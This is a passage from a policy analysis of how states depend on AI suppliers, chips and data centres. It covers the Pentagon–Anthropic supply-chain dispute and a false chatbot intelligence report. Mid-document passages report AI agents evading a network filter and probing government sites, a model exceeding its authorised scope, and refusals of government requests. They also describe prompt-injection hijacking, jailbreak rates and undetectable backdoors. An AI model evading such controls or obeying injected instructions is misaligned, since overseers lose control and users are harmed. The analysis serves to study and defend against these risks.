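Electricity can limit growth too. Including its share of the power for the server and cooling, an accelerator such as the H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts and 400,000 need about 560 megawatts. The rival in the example would have to find another 420 megawatts in two years. With only half of that, it could run 250,000 accelerators, which would reduce its lead from nearly five to one to about three to one.

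A shortage and a deliberate cut-off can both leave a buyer without chips, but they call for different responses. In a shortage, the buyer can pay more, sign a longer contract or wait for new factories. Under an embargo, paying more gets the buyer smuggled or rerouted chips at most, so its government has to negotiate or find another source. Governments can end an embargo in a day by reaching an agreement, but a shortage of memory chips can last until new plants are built.

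Shortages make embargoes more effective. A supplier with spare capacity loses money when it loses a customer, and it will probably lobby its government to lift the restriction. During a shortage, the supplier can sell the same chips to another buyer and loses almost nothing, while the refused customer cannot find spare supply elsewhere.

Shortages also encourage buyers to look beyond the dominant producers, even without an embargo. Apple has lobbied the Trump administration for permission to use memory chips from CXMT, a Chinese company, according to Herald Business. Permission would give CXMT a customer that American policy might otherwise have denied it.

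A government can disguise a denial as a shortage by delaying licences or asking a supplier to serve other customers first. If its order is late, the ministry should find out whether similar buyers in other countries, with contracts of the same date and size, have received theirs. If they have, its diplomats should raise the delay with the supplier's government.

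## Suppliers who can withdraw or change a system a state relies on

A ministry that already owns enough AI chips can wait out a long delay in deliveries. But if it uses a closed model for translation, and the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can stop that work in an afternoon by closing the ministry's account.

### Four powers that need no break-in

A company that supplies a model can withdraw access to it, restrict what customers do with it, replace it with a version that behaves differently, or train it to answer some questions in a particular way. None of this requires a breach, and most of it is routine. For example, developers regularly retire old models. A replacement might translate better on average but make one government's threats sound milder than the old model did.

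How much of this power a supplier keeps depends mainly on who holds the weights.

| Power | Hosted service | Licensed model on the state's servers | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw access | At any moment | By ending the licence, though the installed copy may keep running | None over existing copies |
| Restrict uses | By contract, by training and by blocking requests | By contract and by training | By licence and by training |
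| Change the model | Whenever it likes | Only if the state installs a new version | Only if the state downloads a new version |
| Shape the answers | By training and by hidden instructions added to each request | By training | By training, which the state can partly override with its own |

Changes to an AI system's hidden instructions take effect quickly because they require no retraining. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

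Licences for open-weight models are hard to enforce. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's Llama for military use, which Meta's terms prohibited.

A supplier can shape a model's answers under all three arrangements because it trained the model. It can do this covertly by planting a loyalty, or openly by publishing the rules it trains the model to follow.

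### Two restrictions the Pentagon would not accept

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over such rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began.

The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic supplied the model, and the department and its contractors ran it. An Anthropic executive said the company could not read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in service, and the government did not rebut this evidence. The terms allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical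 means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's demand. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

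Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the department issued formal designations under two laws and gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

The department, not Anthropic, therefore ended the relationship. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company's model. The department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it banned other contractors from using the model. Anthropic called this a contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The six-month requirement is easier to justify if the danger lay in future versions of Claude,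 because the installed copy could not change.

### Each side's case

The department's basic position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. It also had practical worries, because an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. An under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had told the department that the department would have to call for permission in real time if it wanted an exception to either restriction. A commander cannot plan to use a tool if its supplier might refuse permission during an operation.

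Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. It said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the one its executive had asked about.

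Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a deliberately "poisoned" new version. This worry has a technical basis, because the department and its contractors test each version before using it, but an ordinary test can easily miss a backdoor. However, the same worry applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

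### Two laws and two rulings

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not openly stated contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had skipped required procedures. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here" on a new contract.

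The second case went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

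The majority relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused requests from government users. The example in Lin's ruling is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once it was in use, but the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it.

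Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings can stand because the laws are worded differently. The designation Lin struck down remains blocked, but the other is in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling does not stop the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

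Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

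### Is an open refusal a kind of sabotage?

When software won't perform a task a soldier needs, the supplier's honesty about that doesn't help the soldier. The majority's approach makes sense if the law is meant to ensure that systems work when the military needs them.

But the customer can deal with a stated restriction before it causes any harm. The Pentagon knew about both of Anthropic's restrictions when it adopted Claude Gov, and could have bought another model for the prohibited tasks. A victim of covert sabotage doesn't know it needs another model. If it comes to suspect sabotage, it should investigate everything the model has produced, whereas a buyer facing a refusal can negotiate or change supplier.

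The government's better argument is that restrictions trained into a model are less precise than those written in a contract. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and nobody can list every request it will refuse. It might refuse a lawful task that resembles a prohibited one. If Claude refused one in 1,000 permitted requests, a ministry sending it 2,000 reports a day would have about two wrongly refused.

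A buyer can measure how often a model refuses permitted requests. If it sends the model 3,000 such requests and gets no refusals, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true refusal rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the test requests resemble its real work. No comparable test can establish that a model has no backdoor. This difference is a good reason to treat open refusals as a matter of reliability and continuity of supply, and to reserve "sabotage" for deliberate damage. Suppliers will also have less reason to state their limits if doing so gets them labelled as saboteurs.

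### When the service stops for another reason

A supplier may also suspend a model for reasons unrelated to a particular customer. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, was suspended for about 18 days in mid-2026. If the ministry had depended on a model that stopped for that long, it would have accumulated about 36,000 unread reports, at 2,000 a day. If the restored system could process 2,500 a day while 2,000 new ones kept arriving, clearing the backlog would take another 72 days.

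In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The last of these means running a finished model that can do things such as search the web or run commands. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) connects the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

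Both reports describe a pause in training, which would mainly have affected OpenAI's own researchers. Customers lost a future model, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal in reporting that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. For a customer with a working older model, this resembles a halt in chip deliveries. Stopping tool use in a model already in service would be more disruptive. The ministry's model could still translate text that staff pasted in, but it might not be able to search for earlier cables.

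Pausing a model that exceeds its authorised scope is a reasonable safety measure, and a customer should want its supplier to be able to do it. But the customer still needs another way to do its work during the pause.

### Chinese models on the state's own machines

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model avoids having its access suspended, but the strongest downloadable models often come from China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025).

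CAISI tested whether agents would follow malicious instructions placed in material they read while doing a task, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the evaluation, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models tested. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

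The hijacking result matters most to the ministry, because its model spends all day reading documents written by foreigners. The result doesn't suggest that DeepSeek planted anything, since resisting hijacking takes extra training and DeepSeek may have done less of it. CAISI belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, which is a reason to seek independent replication but not to dismiss the measurements. The tested models are now more than a year old, so a buyer would have to repeat the tests on a current one.

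The political answers have a more direct explanation, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules' effect can depend on language. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether mentioning subjects that are politically sensitive in China made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code (*CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software*, 2025). It gave the model 50 programming tasks, each worded in 121 ways, some of which named such subjects, and ran each version five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 percent of the programs when the prompt mentioned none of these subjects, and in 27.2 percent when it said the program was for an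 industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program.

Each variation had 250 prompts, so 27.2 percent is 68 flawed programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the ordinary rate. If the results were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly once in 1,000 trials, but the chance of at least one such gap among 121 variations would be about one in ten. The Tibet result is therefore suggestive by itself, and would be more convincing if other sensitive subjects showed the same pattern in a new test.

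Even if the effect is real, it may not be intentional, though the code is equally insecure for users in these groups either way. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given it negative associations with certain words, which affected unrelated work. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. The model may also have learned from worse code in contexts that resembled some of the prompts.

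The ministry could use a similar design when it swaps the names of states in its own reports. It would need a few hundred reports, and translators to mark any softened threats without knowing which version they are reading.

### A European model on American chips

European governments have to choose between powerful models that are made in two foreign countries and are outside their control. Many already depend on American cloud companies. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market and European providers about 15 percent.

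Supporters of "AI sovereignty" (a state's ability to run and control the AI it needs) often cite the case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. After the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. Even if that is correct, a foreign government's order may determine whether an official can use an American service. Confidentiality is a separate worry. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval.

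If European states used European suppliers, these decisions would fall under European law. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from the French developer Mistral on infrastructure under French control. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a domestic supplier can also refuse its government. But the US government had legal tools against Anthropic, and Anthropic could challenge them in American courts. A European ministry in a similar dispute with an American supplier would not have those tools or much influence over the outcome.

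A European model still runs on foreign chips. When Mistral announced its own computing service in 2025, it planned to start with 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell systems. The US government could refuse to license the next order, and Europe has no comparable accelerator to replace Nvidia's chips.

That reply is correct about dependence, but the two kinds of cut-off take effect at different speeds. If an American company closes a hosted service, the ministry loses its translations that day. If chip sales stopped, a European model would keep running on the chips already installed, unless they had a remote off switch. That would give the ministry time to negotiate or find another source.

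A national model may also be less accurate than the best foreign one. If it made a serious error in 3 percent of summaries and the foreign model in 2 percent, a ministry producing 2,000 summaries a day would get 20 more errors daily, or 7,300 a year, in exchange for protection against a cut-off that might never come. The ministry could instead use the foreign service for everyday work and keep a downloaded model on its own servers as a reserve. It would have to run the reserve on real reports every few months, because changes to the search program or the document store could otherwise leave the reserve unable to take over.

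## How a corrupted answer becomes a wrong state decision

A poisoned model, a false web page or an altered chip can give the ministry's analysts a wrong summary, but the summary does no harm until somebody acts on it. Anyone who argues that AI exposes a state to manipulation therefore has to show how an attack on a computer system leads to a bad decision.

### Five premises and their weak points

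The argument has five premises:

1. An adversary can corrupt an AI system that the state uses.
2. The corruption gets past the state's tests.
3. It affects an answer about something important.
4. Officials act on that answer.
5. The action is costly to reverse.

If all five hold for one system, an adversary can use it to push the state into a damaging decision.

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from laboratories, and no foreign power is publicly confirmed to have changed a government's decision by corrupting a model. This objection is strong for poisoned training data and tampered chips but weaker for false web pages, because propagandists' pages already turn up in chatbots' answers.

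One objection to the second premise is that the ministry can find a general bias by swapping the names of states in old reports and seeing whether the AI's answers change. It can't find a backdoor this way if the testers can't guess the trigger.

Most of what a foreign ministry reads is routine, and an attacker who planted a hidden behaviour two years ago could not have known which reports would matter today. Corruption that appears at random would therefore mostly affect unimportant reports. Corruption frequent enough to be likely to affect an important one would also be easier for testers to find. An attacker avoids this problem by controlling what triggers the behaviour, for example by putting the trigger in a communiqué during a crisis.

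One objection to the fourth premise is that officials rarely base an important decision on one document. If a summary presented an ultimatum as a request, somebody would probably ask the embassy what the other government meant. But the embassy may be using the same model, in which case its answer would not be an independent check.

Governments can undo much of what they do. A minister can withdraw a diplomatic note that was based on a mistranslation, with some embarrassment, but no one can undo a missile strike.

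Even if all five premises are true, the argument doesn't show that a state makes worse decisions with AI than without it. Foreign intelligence services also bribe translators and forge documents, and American and British intelligence about Iraq's weapons was wrong in 2003, when no chatbot was involved. The main difference is scale, because a corrupted model may summarise reports for the whole ministry, while a bribed translator can distort only the reports they handle.

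### What the Pentagon uses, and who checks it

The US Department of Defense gives its staff access to commercial language models through GenAI.mil, a platform it launched in late 2025. Staff can use it to do research, format documents and analyse images or video, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. More than 1.3 million people used it within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to extend AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level.

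Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools, and that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operational decisions. The person who asked the question is therefore probably the first to check a GenAI.mil answer, and sometimes the only one.

Intelligence agencies were interested in AI before chatbots became popular. Fortune (2024) describes a contractor that used AI to analyse unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking and got far better results than people working alone. Analysts now also use chatbots to interpret material and draft reports. They are supposed to check the results, but veteran officials told CNN that the technology increases the pressure to publish quickly and that younger analysts may trust it too readily.

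The US military uses the Maven Smart System to combine data from many sensors and help staff identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that 20 people in one army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days this once took.

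Commanders still decide what to strike, and must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. An optional further step, target vetting, checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note that one of its targets in Iran was a school. US Central Command had reviewed its targets before the operations, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

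Human review is only as strict as the commander requires. Early press reports said Israeli officers in Gaza had only seconds to approve targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had chosen to accept.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

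Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises what CNN's sources said. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

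CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Its account relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. Many other outlets carried the story, but they relied on CNN's reporting and did not independently confirm it.

The incident supports the last two premises. Officers prepared to act on a chatbot's mistake, and the action would have been very hard to reverse, since boarding a Chinese ship by force might have started a fight with China. But nothing in the account suggests tampering, so the incident is not evidence that an adversary can corrupt a military AI system or get past its tests.

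It also gives some support to the objection that people check important claims, because someone did check this one. But they did so very late, and the public accounts don't explain what prompted the check. The standard format probably lengthened the delay, because officers are used to relying on reports that look like that, and the layout gave no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, one source said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

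An attacker might be able to cause the same mistake deliberately. The chatbot drew partly on public sources, so a forged shipping record in one of those sources could conceivably have led to the same report. The officers preparing to board would have had no way to tell whether the error was deliberate.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

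*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

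People changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, until they know enough to be more cautious. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

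Some people who changed their answer moved from a wrong one to a right one. The figures also include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, so people probably switched when the advice disagreed with them more often than these rates suggest.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to answer correctly, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

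Military training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that, because the cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the public and took the test three years later.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The rejection figures are probably much too high, because a cadet who was already right and stayed right seems to have counted as rejecting the AI. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and they can hardly have left out the trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes about 524 trials, and the researchers counted 516.

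The description of the adviser mattered more to the cadets than to the public. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if testing finds the faults that matter, but a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests. A certificate showing that it passed might make officers more willing to follow it.

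A record of accuracy can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Earlier accurate summaries therefore help an attacker who wants the ministry's analysts to miss one threat that a later summary understates.

The experiments probably understate the problem for an official who reads only summaries, because the cadets could look at the aircraft again, while the official may not know the language of the original report. Routine practice can also matter as much as individual judgement. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system contributed to three deaths, partly because crews habitually left the system on its automated settings.

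### Putting numbers on the chain

Suppose the ministry wants to estimate the chance that somebody will manipulate it into a costly decision through its translation system in the coming year. It multiplies the probabilities of the five steps:

5% × 60% × 20% × 30% × 25% = 0.045%, or about 1 in 2,200

The numbers are invented, and each is the chance that a step happens if the earlier ones already have. The 30 percent chance that officials act on the answer is well above the cadets' 8.3 percent because most officials can't check the original. The table shows how the result changes when one step's chance varies across a plausible range and the other four stay the same.

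| Step | Estimate | Range | Chance of a costly manipulated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary corrupts the system | 5% | 1–20% | 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 560 |
| The corruption passes the tests | 60% | 40–90% | 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 1,500 |
| It affects an important answer | 20% | 5–60% | 1 in 8,900 to 1 in 740 |
| Officials act on it | 30% | 10–60% | 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 1,100 |
| The action is costly to reverse | 25% | 10–50% | 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 1,100 |

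Halving any of the five probabilities halves the result, so the least certain one adds the most uncertainty. That is the first, which could change the result by a factor of 20 because nobody has a good estimate of how often intelligence services try to corrupt such systems. The ministry has little control over those attempts, but much more over whether its officials act on a false answer. If it required a translator to read the original before any irreversible action, and this cut the probability of officials acting on a false answer from 30 to 10 percent, the overall chance would fall to 1 in 6,700.

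Using one average figure for each step assumes that the steps are independent, so that an attacker who is good at one is no better than others at the next, which is unlikely. Suppose that one attack in five comes from a skilled intelligence service, for which the last four probabilities are 90, 80, 60 and 50 percent. To keep the averages the same, the figures for all other attackers must be about 53, 5, 23 and 19 percent. The overall chance is then about 1 in 450, nearly five times the first estimate, and almost all of the risk comes from the skilled service.

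The steps can also work against each other. A change slight enough to pass every test may be too slight to alter a decision, and a startling claim is more likely to make somebody check it. Either effect would lower the chance that a corrupted answer leads to a wrong decision.

### When doubt is the aim

An adversary can also do damage by persuading officials to ignore a system that works. Kahn and colleagues give an example that involved no tampering, in which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

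Suppose an air-defence system detects 90 of every 100 incoming missiles and its crews act on 90 percent of its warnings, so they respond to 81 missiles. If an adversary secretly altered the system so that it detected only 80, the crews would respond to 72. If the adversary instead left the system alone and convinced the crews that it was unreliable, and they acted on only half the warnings, they would respond to 45. In this invented case, the crews' loss of trust prevents 36 responses, four times as many as the tampering does.

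An adversary's claim that a government's AI model has a backdoor could be easy to make and hard to disprove. The adversary might publish a real backdoor from an old model and say that the current one has another. Since no test can rule out every backdoor, the government could truthfully say only that it had looked and found none.

None of these experiments tested what happens after an accusation of tampering. The cadets' response to the description of the adviser suggests that doubts about a system can change behaviour, at least in a survey. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system more after it had failed. One proven incident might therefore make officers doubt many later answers, including correct ones.

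The tactic has limits. Crews who have seen a system work for years may ignore a foreign government's accusation, and an adversary that makes several false claims will lose credibility. An accusation also doesn't help an adversary that wants to keep manipulating the same system, because it invites an investigation.

Training officers to be suspicious of AI could make the problem worse if they come to distrust its correct answers as much as its wrong ones. Similarly, if the ministry finds real tampering and warns every department, officials may also stop using systems that were not tampered with. But if it keeps quiet, another department may act on the next false summary.

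## Sabotage of data centres, and whether the threat of it deters

An adversary that can't change the ministry's summaries may still be able to stop them by damaging the data centre where the model runs. Hackers have attacked data centres for decades, but physical attacks on them are new in 2026, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. In 2025, three American authors argued that the threat of such attacks could deter the leading states from racing to build the most powerful AI.

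### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) dates the strikes to the early hours of 1 March. Drones hit two buildings in the United Arab Emirates directly, and one that landed near a third building, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to the AWS statement in Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry's vulnerability*.

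The impacts weakened the buildings and interrupted their power supply, and water from the fire-fighting damaged more equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that the risk of fire led to a power cut and that AWS then had to wait for permission to switch the power back on. Even undamaged servers could not run until the power returned.

Dozens of AWS services failed or slowed down. Banking apps and other services stopped working, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). AWS told customers in the region to move their work to other parts of the world.

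Reports differ on when the attacks on AWS's sites in Bahrain began. Egypt Independent dates the first to 30 April and the second to 21 July, but AWS had already reported drone damage there in March. The CNN report may cover only missile attacks, in which case Iran damaged the sites at least three times in five months.

It is also unclear whether Iran was aiming at AWS in March. Early in the war, Iran published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that it planned to strike, including some belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. After the July attack, it said it had hit the site because Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Those statements are good evidence that the July attack was deliberate, but weaker evidence that the March attack was.

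### Why the spare sites failed too

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which have separate power supplies. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can carry on if one fails. AWS keeps a region's zones within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them almost instantly. This separation is enough to protect against a fire or a local power cut, but a war can easily spread across 100 kilometres, and Bahrain's main island is only about 50 kilometres long.

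Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of a long failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of a war in which each zone has an even chance of going down. The war alone gives a chance of about 1 in 400 of losing all three (0.02 × 0.5³). The figures are invented, but they show how one common cause can take down all three zones even when separate accidents would very rarely do so.

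In Bahrain, a second zone went down in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS told customers that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain, because the damage had gone beyond what its backup arrangements could withstand (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). AWS also said it had lost all data in one of the UAE's three zones that customers had not also stored elsewhere. It was still working on the other two zones and on equipment that the zones share. It expected to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

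Hindustan Times said the sites in both countries were still offline that week. This roughly fits AWS's account, since AWS said it was working on two of the UAE zones but did not say they were back in normal service.

AWS said most customers in both countries had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent, some by using backups. The strikes therefore did the most lasting harm to customers whose only copy of their data was in a damaged location.

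### What a strike would do to an AI data centre

The damaged AWS sites were general cloud facilities, which store data and run ordinary software such as banking apps. A data centre built to train AI models is no harder to hit. Philip Wray, who heads property insurance at MSIG USA, told CNN that data centres are in effect giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and that little can be done to protect them from bombs. AI sites also tend to be larger, which makes them easier targets.

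A strike would have different consequences, however, because the most valuable product of a training site is a file of weights, which is easy to copy. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single disk. The files needed to resume an unfinished training run are several times larger but still easy to store elsewhere. A developer that copied them off-site every day would lose at most a day of training progress.

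The chips are much harder to replace. Suppose a strike destroys 100,000 accelerators halfway through a 100-day training run, and the developer has a reserve site with 20,000. The remaining 50 days of work would take about 250 days there, assuming speed depends only on the number of chips. If chips were scarce, or a supplier's government had cut off sales, the developer might not be able to buy replacements before then.

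Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so its owner could move it to another site within hours if that site had room. The Gulf strikes show that cheap weapons can put a data centre out of use for months, but not how long an attack would delay an AI developer, which depends mostly on the developer's spare capacity.

### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

Covert sabotage makes a machine or a calculation go wrong in a way that the victim blames on something else, whereas the owner of a burned building knows it was attacked.

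The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program the United States and Israel created to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes how Stuxnet made the centrifuges spin out of control while showing their operators normal readings. Its makers wanted to gain time for negotiations by causing gradual damage that engineers could not explain. Stuxnet went undetected for three years, until it spread beyond the enrichment plant and crashed other computers. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

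*fast16*, published in April 2026 by the American security company SentinelOne, describes a program from 2005 that corrupted calculations instead of machines. The program altered engineering software as the computer loaded it, so that the software produced slightly wrong results. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a second machine would probably have got the same wrong answer.

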